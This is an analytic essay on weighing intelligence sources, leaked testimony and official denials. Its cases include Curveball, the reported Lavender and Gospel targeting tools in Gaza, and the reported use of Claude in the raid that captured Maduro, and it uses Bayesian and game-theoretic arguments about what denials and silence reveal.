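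Finally, analysts don't convert the grade into a probability. Tucker roughly equates the letter with the probability of the report if the claim is true, and the number with the prior probability of the claim, and complains that analysts write the two side by side without combining them. The same source can make a familiar claim probable but leave a strange one improbable, so a reader who sees "B3" and "B5" has to guess how probable each claim is.

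A 1 means that other sources have confirmed the report, so the number isn't purely a prior, either. An analyst who treats the 1 as a prior and then adds one of those sources as new evidence counts that source twice.

### Confirmation that isn't

Confirmation is very valuable when the sources are independent. Tucker imagines two people who have never communicated and who each guess at a seven-digit code that they say they can't remember. The chance that their guesses would match by luck is one in ten million. If they do match, and analysts can rule out other explanations, such as both people thinking of a well-known taxi company's phone number, the analysts can be confident that they have the code, even though neither source was. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence. If everyone is guessing, it takes seven people for the chance that they all say yes to fall below 1 percent.

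If two strangers separately describe the same odd error message on a targeting screen, they may establish more than several people who agree that the army "uses AI". But the two strangers have to be independent sources, meaning that their errors have no common cause.

Circular reporting occurs when one report arrives by several routes and people mistake it for several confirmations. A newspaper prints a rumour, an embassy includes it in a cable, a minister who has read the cable repeats it, and a second newspaper quotes the minister. Suppose the prior odds that the rumour is true were 1 to 4 and the first report had a likelihood ratio of 4, which makes the odds even. A second, independent report of equal strength would raise the probability to 80 percent. A repetition of the first report should leave it at 50 percent, but a reader who mistakes the repetition for an independent report will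 raise it to 80.

As a safeguard, the code allows a 1 only when analysts are certain that the information comes from a different source. To be certain, they must know where each report began, which is hard to find out because intelligence services hide their sources even from allies.

### Curveball

The Iraqi engineer Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, codenamed Curveball, sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories in which Iraq made biological weapons. Under the code, he was an F as a source. His story would have been about a 3, because Iraq had hidden a biological weapons program from United Nations inspectors until 1995.

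In March 2005, the presidential commission chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb described how this untested claim became an official American judgment. The Germans passed summaries of their interviews with Curveball to the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports based on them without checking whether he was telling the truth. In October 2002, the American agencies' joint assessment stated that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological agents. The commission found that this judgment rested almost entirely on Curveball, whom the Germans did not let American officers question until March 2004, a year after the invasion.

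When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003, it appeared to have four sources. He cited an eyewitness, who was Curveball, and three others. One of the three was a defector introduced by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice in May 2002 that the defector was a fabricator, but nobody had withdrawn his report, and analysts began using it again. Analysts had also counted an asylum seeker's report as support, but he took back his account in October 2003.

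This part of the story is false corroboration rather than strictly circular reporting, because these men were not simply repeating Curveball. The case of the trailers that American forces found in Iraq in 2003 is closer to circular reporting. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency identified them as mobile weapons plants partly because they resembled what Curveball had described, and then treated them as confirmation of his story. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to search for the weapons, concluded in 2004 that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen.

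Analysts also had evidence against him. Satellite pictures of the site he described showed a wall where trailers were supposed to come and go. According to the commission, analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. After the war, investigators learned that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the work on mobile laboratories began. The commission also faulted CIA leaders for not telling policymakers about serious doubts about him. He admitted to the Guardian in 2011 that he had made the story up.

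Tucker thinks the amount of detail in Curveball's account helped persuade people, when it should have made them more doubtful. A claim that Iraq has laboratories on trucks of a certain design is less likely beforehand than a claim that it has some weapons somewhere. Such detail is strong evidence when a second, independent source supplies it too. It is much weaker evidence when it comes from one source, particularly if that source is a chemical engineer who knows what a plausible laboratory would contain.

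### Describing the source instead of grading it

After the Iraq failure, the United States moved towards describing sources in words. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* lists the standards for analysts in ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. One standard requires analysts to properly describe the quality and credibility of their sources. A companion directive, ICD 206, first issued in 2007, explains how. Analysts have to cite the reports behind their judgments and attach short "source descriptors", which can cover a source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and the risk of deception. The directive also encourages analysts to sum up the strengths and weaknesses of their sources as a whole and note which ones matter most to the conclusions.

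Under the code, a contractor's first leak about a targeting tool might be graded F3. A descriptor could state that he maintained the software until March but never sat with the officers who approved targets, that he opposes the program, and that he heard about the approvals from one of those officers. A reader could then believe him about the software but withhold judgment about the approvals. An honest descriptor of Curveball would have had to state that no American had questioned him about his claims and that nobody had verified his access.

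A descriptor such as "good access" can mean as many things as the grade "fairly reliable", and descriptors don't include probabilities. They can expose circular reporting only if the analyst knows where the information originally came from.

Other proposals keep some kind of scale. A military data standard described by Ulicny and colleagues counts the independent sources that confirm a report, which is an improvement on the single word "confirmed". It also defines "not usually reliable" as less than 70 percent accurate over time, so a source who is right two times in three would get that grade. Icard (2023) proposes grading sources as honest, imprecise or dishonest and their claims as true, indeterminate or false. Kelly and colleagues mention this proposal as worth testing. It would at least separate dishonest sources from imprecise ones, which a D grade does not.

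Samet wanted to replace both scales with a single number for the probability that a report is true, based on everything known about it, and 21 of his 37 captains favoured a single scale. Analysts would then have to combine the two judgements, which the code does not make them do. But a reader told "60 percent" could not tell whether a reliable source had reported something unlikely or an unreliable source had reported something likely. The figure would also include the analyst's prior odds, which a reader with different background knowledge could not remove. A likelihood ratio for each report would be more useful to someone combining several leaks, although analysts might well disagree about those ratios as much as Samet's captains disagreed about "fairly reliable".

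## Leaked testimony and leaked documents

A leak is information that an insider gives to outsiders without the organization's permission, or apparently without it. Much of what outsiders know about AI in combat first came from leaks, usually an insider's recollections and occasionally a written order, slides or a recording.

### What gives a leak weight

A source's access matters most in judging leaked testimony. An officer who approved targets knows what he did at his own screen, but he probably learned from someone else how many names were on the army's list. News reports often attribute both kinds of claim to "sources", so readers have to work out which ones the source could have observed.

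Specific details make testimony more credible if outsiders can check them and the source could not have read them somewhere. The officers who spoke to Abraham said that Lavender learns the characteristics of known militants and looks for the same characteristics in everyone else. He also obtained footage and slides of the 2023 talk by Unit 8200's head of AI, which contain the same description. But Israeli media had covered the talk, so an impostor could have given that description. The name Lavender was better evidence of access, because it was new to the public and the military later acknowledged a tool of that name.

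People rarely invent stories that could get them prosecuted. One source told Abraham that he had once added about 1,200 people to a system for tracking targets to their homes, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. He took a risk by talking at all, because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, as the Washington Post noted in its own investigation in December 2024.

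But a confession can also shift blame. An officer who says he was only "a stamp of approval" damages his own reputation, but he also blames his commanders and the software for the deaths. The man who added 1,200 names left himself no such excuse, so his statement is more convincing.

Vetting a source does more to establish who he is than what happened. An editor who knows a source's identity can vet him partly by asking colleagues. Five people in Unit 8200 confirmed to Abraham that their commander had written a 2021 book, under a pen name, arguing for a "target machine". Colleagues would know that, but not how long one officer spent on one name at five in the morning. An outlet that has not met the sources can't even establish who they are. Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, told Fortune readers that the magazine could not verify the officers' accounts.

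### Who talks, and what they could see

Leaked testimony comes only from people who chose to talk. Suppose a targeting unit has 100 officers, of whom 30 saw colleagues approve strikes carelessly and 70 saw only careful work. If one in ten of those who saw carelessness talks to a reporter, and one in a hundred of the others does, about four in five of the reporter's sources will describe carelessness. They would be telling the truth, and the reporter could correctly conclude that careless approvals happened, but she would be badly wrong to treat her sources as a fair sample of the unit.

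This kind of selection probably affected the Lavender story. Democracy Now!, summarizing an interview with Abraham, describes his sources as "shocked by committing atrocities". One of them, a senior officer Abraham calls B., said he spoke partly because he thought the killing would endanger Israelis in the long run. According to the Washington Post, about 300 soldiers worked in the army's target center early in the war, so the six officers who spoke to Abraham are a small share of the people who could have talked.

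Not all six were disillusioned, though. One defended relying on Lavender for junior militants, saying that in war nobody has time to investigate each one. B. himself said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A shared grievance can't explain why someone who approves of a practice describes it much as its critics do.

Insiders also see only part of an organization. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender could describe the training data, but he could not see from that job how officers later used the results. Cox, the former military lawyer who criticized Elliott's analysis, wrote that unnamed sources may or may not be unbiased and well informed, and that scholars should treat such coverage with extreme caution. This is fair, but the amount of caution should depend on what each source could have seen.

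Organizations authorize some leaks. Officials speak anonymously to test reactions to a policy, damage an opponent or explain themselves without having to answer for it later. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, cited a senior Israeli officer who said, on condition of anonymity, that the army had changed its rules because Israel faced an existential threat. This explanation favoured the army, and the officer may well have had permission to give it.

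An anonymous source may be a dissenter or someone the organization authorized to leak. To judge which, outsiders can ask whether the disclosure helps the organization in a current dispute, and whether anyone has tried to find and punish the source. An authorized leaker may have excellent access, but the organization has chosen what to disclose.

### Six officers and one journalist

Abraham's investigation appeared on April 3, 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and Local Call, its Hebrew-language sister. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) used the officers' accounts, which he had shared with the newspaper in advance. All three outlets relied on his interviews with the same six people for their main claims, so they are not three independent sources. All six had served in the war and had first-hand involvement in using AI to generate targets, but they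 did not all support every claim.

| Claim | Officers behind it | Could they have observed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender played a central role in the bombing | All six | Each could see his or her own part |
| It listed as many as 37,000 people | Four | Only with a view of the whole list |
| About 10 percent of the people it marked were not militants | B. and an unstated number of others | Only if they ran or read the internal check |
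| A human check took about 20 seconds | B. alone | Yes, B. was describing his own work |
| Officers could kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant | Two | Yes, as a rule they worked under |

The 20-second figure comes from the fewest sources, but those sources had the best access. More officers gave the figure of 37,000, though they may all have heard it at one briefing.

We no longer have to rely on the officers' word that the army sought and acquired such a tool. The commander called for one in his 2021 book, and the speaker in the 2023 talk described one that the army first used in the fighting of May 2021. The Washington Post dates Lavender's development to 2020. Abraham writes that the army developed it for the current war, but this seems wrong or loosely worded, because the same article mentions that officers had previously used it as an auxiliary tool.

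Later reporting also supports what the six said about staff having access to Lavender and using it. Kingsley and other reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Sixteen people described Lavender as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses.

It is less clear what Lavender does. Abraham's sources said that it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant, and three people gave the Washington Post a similar description. The Israeli military calls it a database, as the sixteen did. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a program that rates people can produce a list of those with high ratings, and an officer who only looked people up would have seen a database.

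The figure of 37,000 is the size of the list at its peak, not the number of people the army approved for attack or killed. B. said the number changed all the time because it depended on the army's threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. When the threshold was low, the list included police officers and civil defense workers. American and Israeli estimates from before the war, cited by the Guardian, support his account. They put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. Lavender also looked for members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, which could account for some of the difference. The rest suggests that either the estimates were low or the list included many people who were not fighters.

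The 10 percent error rate has a clearer origin. The sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90 percent of the time. That sample is large enough, because with 300 names, chance alone would rarely move the result by more than three or four percentage points.

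The 10 percent error rate is uncertain because it depends on whom the checkers counted as correctly marked. The source who had worked with the training team said that its members used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers in the training data. If the checkers used the term equally loosely, they would have counted civil defense workers as correctly marked, and the share of people who were not fighters would have been above 10 percent. B. also said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, where errors are likely to be more common. Nobody has said that the sample came from the list at its largest, when it had 37,000 people, so the 10 percent rate does not establish that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people.

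B. said he spent 20 seconds checking that each target was a man, and did this dozens of times a day. A strike then still depended on an assessment of the likely harm to civilians. Other officers told Abraham that the check of the target's sex was the only one required for junior militants.

Later sources describe a wider range of vetting practices. The Washington Post reported that analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet recommendations from Lavender and a related tool. Two people told the Post that the army had once required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked with no corroboration, and another person said that at certain times it was enough for the target to be male.

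Kingsley found the same unevenness. At least eight officers said that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit. Three officers said that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm someone as a militant, though the military denies that this was its policy. Other units would confirm a person only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing.

Some units therefore probably made very brief checks early in the war, but there is little reason to think that 20 seconds was normal across the army. This assumes that the later sources were not the same officers talking to more reporters, which readers cannot check.

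The six also disagreed about timing. Several said the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. But an officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, after which the army stopped to save bombs. If both accounts are exactly right, the army began its loosest checking just as that bombing was ending. Another source recalled that officers added tens of thousands of people to the home-tracking systems a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. These discrepancies make it less likely that the officers had agreed on a story, but they also make it hard to say how many deaths Lavender contributed to.

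The reports changed the view of at least one specialist, Noah Sylvia of RUSI. He had been sceptical of earlier stories about the Gospel, an Israeli tool that recommends buildings to bomb, whereas Lavender marks people. In RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, he wrote that any army, even Israel's, was unlikely to be using an AI sophisticated and autonomous enough to weigh many kinds of data and produce a finished target. He doubted that commanders trusted AI enough to allow this, and thought it more likely that software pointed out patterns and humans created the targets. He also wrote that military lawyers had to approve every target.

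After Abraham's article, Sylvia wrote for RUSI that the reporting on Lavender had challenged many assumptions. He now thought it unlikely that a lawyer had rigorously examined every strike. He changed his view partly because of the leak and partly because of the publicly known number of strikes, which he thought supported the claim that people were not thoroughly analysing each target. He still described the reported facts as contentious.

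Human Rights Watch could confirm only a little of what the officers said. It established that the army has a tool that tracks phones and alerts operators when a target enters a particular place. This matches the officers' description of a system called "Where's Daddy?", but Human Rights Watch could confirm no other technical details. It also noted that nobody without access to Lavender can fully know what raises a person's score. Because it could not document when or where the army used any of the tools, its work neither supports nor undermines the figures of 37,000, 10 percent and 20 seconds.

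### Claude in the raid that captured Maduro

In early January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. On February 13, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a data company whose tools the Pentagon commonly uses. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* cited two unnamed sources of its own, who said the military used Claude during the operation itself and not only to prepare for it.

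Neither outlet could say precisely what Claude did, though Axios noted that the military had used it before to analyze satellite imagery and intelligence. Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's report, and in March NPR's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) still included a note that NPR had not independently confirmed it. The Defense Department declined to comment, and Anthropic would not discuss any specific operation. The Journal and Axios may have had some of the same sources.

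The claim needed little evidence because it was not surprising. Claude was then the only AI model available on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Anthropic openly said that government agencies used it for a wide variety of intelligence work, so someone in a large operation was likely to have used it.

For the same reason, the claim is not very informative. "Used in the raid" could mean that an analyst asked Claude to summarize a report, or that Claude helped to decide whom to shoot. *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Anthropic banned "lethal" or "kinetic" uses of its technology, so summarizing a report would have been routine, but helping to decide whom to shoot would probably have breached the company's terms. On the six deployment questions, there is good evidence that the Pentagon sought, acquired and installed Claude, and fair evidence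 that it used Claude in the raid, but almost no evidence about Claude's task or any checking of its work.

Sources also gave conflicting accounts of what Anthropic did after the raid. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* summarizes the Journal's account, in which an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had deployed the model. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official made the more serious claim that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive, in a way that implied disapproval, whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Gioino, citing The Hill, adds that the Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and passed it on to the Pentagon.

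Anthropic denied having expressed concerns to any partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated the denial to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in person. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since an engineer could have asked a technical question about how Claude had run, and a listener worried about losing access to it could have heard a threat.

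The official also had a reason to prefer the threatening version. The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and was considering ending the relationship, and the story made Anthropic look like an unreliable supplier. This looks like an authorized leak, although the official remained anonymous. The same official conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialized government work. That concession is more credible because it weakened the Pentagon's bargaining position.

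In March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told the story under his own name. In a podcast interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he recalled worrying that the software might fail or refuse in "the next fight like this one". His account nearly confirms that the military had relied on Claude in the raid. It is weaker evidence about the inquiry, because that conversation was between two companies and he worked for neither.

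The lawsuit that followed challenged the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) records that the company sued on March 9 and won a preliminary injunction on March 26. Parloff, who covered a later hearing for the legal publication Lawfare, reported Anthropic's argument that the designation punished it for protected speech, which a judge can rule on without finding out what Claude did in Venezuela.

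Anthropic stated in its complaint, according to NPR, that it had worked with contractors such as Palantir since 2024 to assist government operations. This confirms a route by which Claude could have been used in the raid, but not that it was used. In a sworn declaration summarized by AIChief, Sarah Heck of Anthropic denied that anyone at the company had asked for the power to approve military operations. Lying under oath is a crime, so her statement deserves more weight than a press release. But it concerned the negotiations with the Pentagon, not what someone may have asked Palantir.

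Later coverage dropped some of the original caution. In its first report, Axios wrote that it was not clear whether the use of Claude in the raid was tied to the Palantir partnership. By late February, Axios stated the connection as fact without citing a source. Its reporters may have confirmed it in the meantime, but readers can't tell, and anyone who read only the later article wouldn't know the connection had been in doubt.

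### What documents can prove

A document can settle points that people remember badly. Abraham's sources disagreed about whether they could kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. Kingsley describes an order of October 7, 2023 in which the military leadership let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The order establishes what the leadership authorized and when. The officer who said 15 may still have been right, since his unit may have applied a lower limit, and the order does not show how often officers used the full allowance.

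An authentic document can mislead when related ones are missing. On October 8 the high command allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and two days later it removed the limit. A reporter who had obtained only the first order would have described a two-day rule as the policy of the war. Even the full text of an order does not show how officers understood it. Military officials told the Times that the limit was a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, said that mid-ranking officers might have taken it as a quota to fill.

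Leaked drafts often mislead, because organizations write down many things that they never do. Suppose a leaked manual from the border agency in the invented example requires an interpreter to check every translation. If the manual is a draft that managers rejected as too expensive, it is evidence that somebody thought of the rule but almost no evidence that anyone followed it. A signature, a date and a distribution list make it more likely that a document took effect, so a leaked page without them deserves less weight.

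Leaked documents can be forged. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States obtained letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that the letters were not authentic. One letter, dated 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Outsiders could check that mistake, but a more careful forger would have avoided it.

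Investigators test whether a document is real by comparing it with facts that its supposed author would have known. Human Rights Watch did this with evacuation data that the Israeli military had apparently published by accident. The troop positions in the data matched the Israeli advance in mid-November 2023, and the population figures matched a census about ten years old. The researchers could not definitively confirm where the data had originated or what the army used it for, even though it came from the military's website.

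The Times reporters instead verified the military orders with officers who knew what was in them. This method is sound, but the documents' authenticity then depends partly on testimony. If the same person hands over a document and vouches for it, the reader has only one source.

Sometimes no document contains the answer. Former officials told the Washington Post that intelligence reports for senior Israeli commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, and one doubted that the reports' writers always knew. Even a complete set of those reports would not have shown which targets Lavender had first identified. Eleven officers told Kingsley and the other reporters that when the army reviewed its strikes, it rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed. The memories of the people who checked names before attacks may be the only record of how carefully they did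 so.

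## Official denials, partial admissions and silence

An organization accused in a leak can deny the story, admit part of it or refuse to comment. A denial counts against a claim only if the organization would be less likely to issue it were the claim true. Some readers think a denial cancels the leak, while others ignore it because they assume the organization would have denied the story anyway. That assumption is correct for only some organizations.

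Suppose a defence ministry denies 90 percent of the false stories about its software and 60 percent of the true ones. A denial is then two-thirds as likely if a story is true as if it is false, so it lowers the probability of a story from 50 percent to 40 percent. The absence of a denial is stronger evidence. The ministry leaves 40 percent of true stories undenied but only 10 percent of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise the same story from 50 percent to 80 percent. If the ministry denied 90 percent of true stories too, its denials would not change the probability at all.

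Nobody has such figures for a real ministry, so outsiders have to estimate them, mainly from how much a false denial would harm the people who issue it.

### Cheap talk and costly lies

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a receiver can learn from such messages. The sender knows some quantity, such as how long analysts spend on each target, and the receiver's response to the message affects them both. If the sender wants the receiver to believe a somewhat higher figure than the true one, exact figures are useless, because the sender would inflate them and the receiver knows it. The sender can still credibly report a rough band, such as "minutes" or "hours". More bands are possible when the two parties' interests are closer, but when their interests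 are far enough apart, only one band is left and the message conveys nothing.

An army press officer who wants the public to think that checks are careful, regardless of how careful they are, would call them "rigorous" whether they took 20 seconds or two hours. The same army has more reason to be accurate with an ally that is about to connect its own aircraft to the system, since both would suffer from a mistake.

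*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) tested the theory in a laboratory. As predicted, senders conveyed less information when their interests diverged from the receivers', but they still conveyed more than the theory predicts. Professional spokespeople may find it easier to avoid revealing this extra information.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a disincentive to lie. An audit may catch the liar, faking evidence takes work, and many people dislike lying. With no disincentive, the model reverts to cheap talk, and with a very strong one, senders come close to telling the truth. In between, almost everyone exaggerates and receivers discount what they hear, so a sender who told the plain truth would seem worse than she is. If an army described its mediocre checks as mediocre, outsiders might assume they were terrible,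 which could be one reason official accounts of such checks are so glowing.

American securities law can penalize false official denials because it forbids untrue statements about facts that matter to investors. Basic Incorporated, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, although it had been in contact with its eventual buyer since September 1976. Shareholders who had sold before the merger sued. In *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the idea that early merger talks are automatically too unimportant for the law to cover.

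The next day, the law firm Wachtell Lipton advised its clients in *No Comment* (1988) that the ruling showed the importance of answering "no comment", which remained lawful. The law penalizes some false denials, but as Langevoort (2025) explains, courts penalize silence only where a company already had a duty to disclose. A listed company's denial therefore deserves more weight than the same words from an army's press office, if the fact is important enough to investors for the law to apply.

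Even businesses sometimes issue false or misleading denials. *What 'no comment' really means in M&A* (Primack, 2014) discusses a case in which Reuters quoted the head of the messaging company Viber denying a deal in the same week that the Japanese company Rakuten agreed to buy Viber for about $900 million.

### When silence gives something away

If companies deny false rumours and say "no comment" to true ones, outsiders can infer from a "no comment" that the rumour is true. The Los Angeles Times' *Silence, and Truth, Is Golden* warned after the *Basic* ruling that people would probably draw this inference.

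Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom had each published a general version of this argument in 1981. They assumed that senders can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Suppose five agencies have audited their targeting software and found error rates of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent. If all five keep quiet, outsiders will assume each has the average rate, 6 percent, so the two best agencies gain by publishing. The average among the silent agencies then rises to 8 percent, so the agency with 6 percent publishes. That raises the average to 9 percent, so the agency with 8 percent publishes too. Only the worst agency stays silent, and outsiders can infer that its error rate is 10 percent.

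Real agencies do not behave like this, and economists have found several reasons. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, mention three from earlier research:

- Outsiders may not know whether the organization has the evidence at all. An army that never measured its error rate is silent for a different reason from one that measured it and was horrified.
- Disclosure can be costly in itself, for instance if it exposes a classified system.
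- The audience may be naive and fail to hold silence against anyone.

Ali and colleagues add a fourth, which is that the sender may be better off if the receiver stays uncertain. A shopper who proves how much she would pay for something will have to pay exactly that. Ali and colleagues show that many outcomes are stable in such cases, including one in which nobody discloses anything. An army is in a similar position because its enemy would use proof of what the software can detect to avoid detection.

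An organization's choice to disclose also depends on its audience. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) concerns senders who do not know what their audience wants to hear. For example, proof that analysts spend an hour on each target might please a foreign ally but anger voters who want more strikes.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. With security agencies, people probably make the opposite error just as often and read too much into silence. If an agency answers "no comment" to every question about its software, another "no comment" reveals nothing. For this reason, the Pentagon's refusal to discuss Claude's part in the Maduro raid is weak evidence.

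A blanket policy of refusing to comment hides the truth only if the organization follows it even when the truth is flattering. Suppose an agency denies 70 percent of false stories but answers "no comment" to the other 30 percent and to all true stories. A "no comment" is then about 3.3 times as likely if a story is true as if it is false. Outsiders can check how consistently an agency refuses to comment by looking at how it answered earlier questions of the same sort.

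### When the spokesperson believes the statement

Fricker says hearers should watch for signs of insincerity, but this helps little with an organization, because its spokesperson is seldom the person who knows the facts. In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), Jennifer Lackey argues that a group lies when it states something it believes to be false and aims to deceive. An authorized spokesperson can make the statement for the group. The group's beliefs depend on its operative members, roughly those with the authority to make decisions on the subject. A ministry can therefore lie through a press officer who believes the statement is true.

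Lackey developed this account partly against philosophers who think a group believes whatever its members jointly agree to accept. In one of her cases, the directors of a tobacco company all know that smoking is dangerous, but for financial reasons they agree that the company's official position is that smoking is safe. On the rival view, the company believes smoking is safe and so cannot be lying when it says so. That seems clearly wrong, and the view would excuse almost any organization that stuck to its official position.

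Her account is less helpful when only lower-level staff know the truth. If engineers know what a customer is doing but executives do not, the executives' denial is false without being a lie. The company may still be to blame, perhaps because it arranged not to find out. For an outsider trying to learn what happened, blame matters less than who briefed the spokesperson and whether that person could have known.

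### Reading the scope of a denial

A denial rules out only what its wording covers and its author was able to check. Four questions help establish a denial's scope.

1. What exact claim does the author deny? Words such as "autonomously", "policy" and "sole" can shrink a denial a great deal.
2. What did the author search before denying it?
3. What could the author not see?
4. What does the author concede?

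*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions about what could go wrong* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military. The reporters' documents showed the military buying OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Both can be true, since a customer of Microsoft need not be a partner of OpenAI. OpenAI's denial ruled out a direct relationship but did not address whether the military used its models.

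Concessions are usually the most credible part of an official statement because they support some of what critics say, but the organization chooses which ones to make. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman who shows a buyer a chart that makes one model look cheap to run. Even if the chart is accurate, the buyer should wonder what other charts the salesman chose not to show.

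### The Israeli military on Habsora and Lavender

The IDF has described Lavender publicly several times. Its first reply, from April 3, 2024, appears in full in the Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). In June 2024 the IDF (2024) published a longer statement on Lavender and Habsora, the Hebrew name for the Gospel. It last updated this statement on October 19, 2026, a month after the premiere of *NAZA*. The updated page does not mark which sentences are new.

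| Subject | Reply of April 2024 | Statement as updated in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | No AI system identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one | No AI system selects targets autonomously |
| What Lavender is | "Simply a database", not a system | A "general-purpose database" and a technical tool |
| People in it | Not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack | The same; inclusion alone cannot justify targeting someone |
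| Checking | Directives require analysts to examine targets independently | Rules require an analyst to identify the target, an intelligence officer to approve it and a commander to decide on the strike |
| Errors | No figure | No figure, but the tools "reduce the risk of errors" |

The IDF's denial about AI has become narrower. In April it denied using any AI that identifies militants or predicts who is one. This was hard to reconcile with an earlier talk by Unit 8200's head of AI about "finding new terrorists". The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* contrasts the April denial with a 2021 Jerusalem Post report, in which an intelligence official said Israel had won its first "AI war" with the help of machine learning systems that produced targets. The IDF's updated statement rules out only AI that selects targets "autonomously". It does not repeat the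 broader denial, though the IDF has not withdrawn it.

The IDF's narrower denial, that its tools select targets autonomously, does not address the main accusation. The officers Abraham interviewed said that a human approved each target, sometimes within seconds. A tool that rates people and leaves a hurried analyst to approve the result does not select targets autonomously, so the IDF and the officers could both be right. The IDF also denies using the tools to strike targets "inconsistently with international law", but that is a legal conclusion, and people could accept every fact the officers reported and still disagree about it.

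The April reply has similar limits. The IDF called some of the claims baseless and said others reflected a "flawed understanding" of its directives and the law, but it did not specify which claims were which. It denied having any "policy" to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes, which does not address what happened without one. It also said that its legal policy on who counts as a lawful target had not changed during the war. That could be true even if commanders had relaxed the limits on civilian deaths, as the New York Times later reported, because those limits are separate from the rules on who can be targeted.

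Most of the updated statement concerns rules. A standard operating procedure "binds all intelligence officers", the regulations "do not permit" technology to identify targets in place of humans, and neither tool can be the sole basis for a target. A rule is some evidence of practice, because soldiers follow many rules, but it is weaker evidence when the accusation is that soldiers under pressure broke that rule or followed it only in name. Elliott similarly distinguished how the procedure should work from what officers did with it.

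The IDF makes some claims about practice, such as that an analyst always identifies the target. An analyst who glances at a name to confirm that it belongs to a man might fit that description. For Habsora, the IDF adds that the analyst must have "thoroughly explored" a suggestion. It doesn't use that phrase about Lavender, although its general rules on analysts and approval cover both systems.

In its statement, the IDF does not describe any search, such as reviewing a sample of strikes, timing the checks or asking the units concerned. It would be useful to know what share of suggestions analysts rejected. If they rejected a third, they were reading the files. If they rejected almost none, either the software was very accurate or the checking was nominal. The IDF could presumably calculate this share for at least some units.

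The IDF's concessions are more informative than its denials. It acknowledges that Habsora and Lavender exist and that intelligence analysts use them, that it first used Habsora operationally in 2021, and that Habsora suggests which physical objects an analyst should look at. Four days after the IDF's first reply, according to UPI (2024), a spokesman was defending the use of Lavender. In February 2025 the IDF told Mednick and colleagues that its AI tools "make more targets faster", though not at the expense of accuracy. It volunteered this but declined to answer their detailed questions about American commercial products. This selective silence may have been meant to protect its suppliers.

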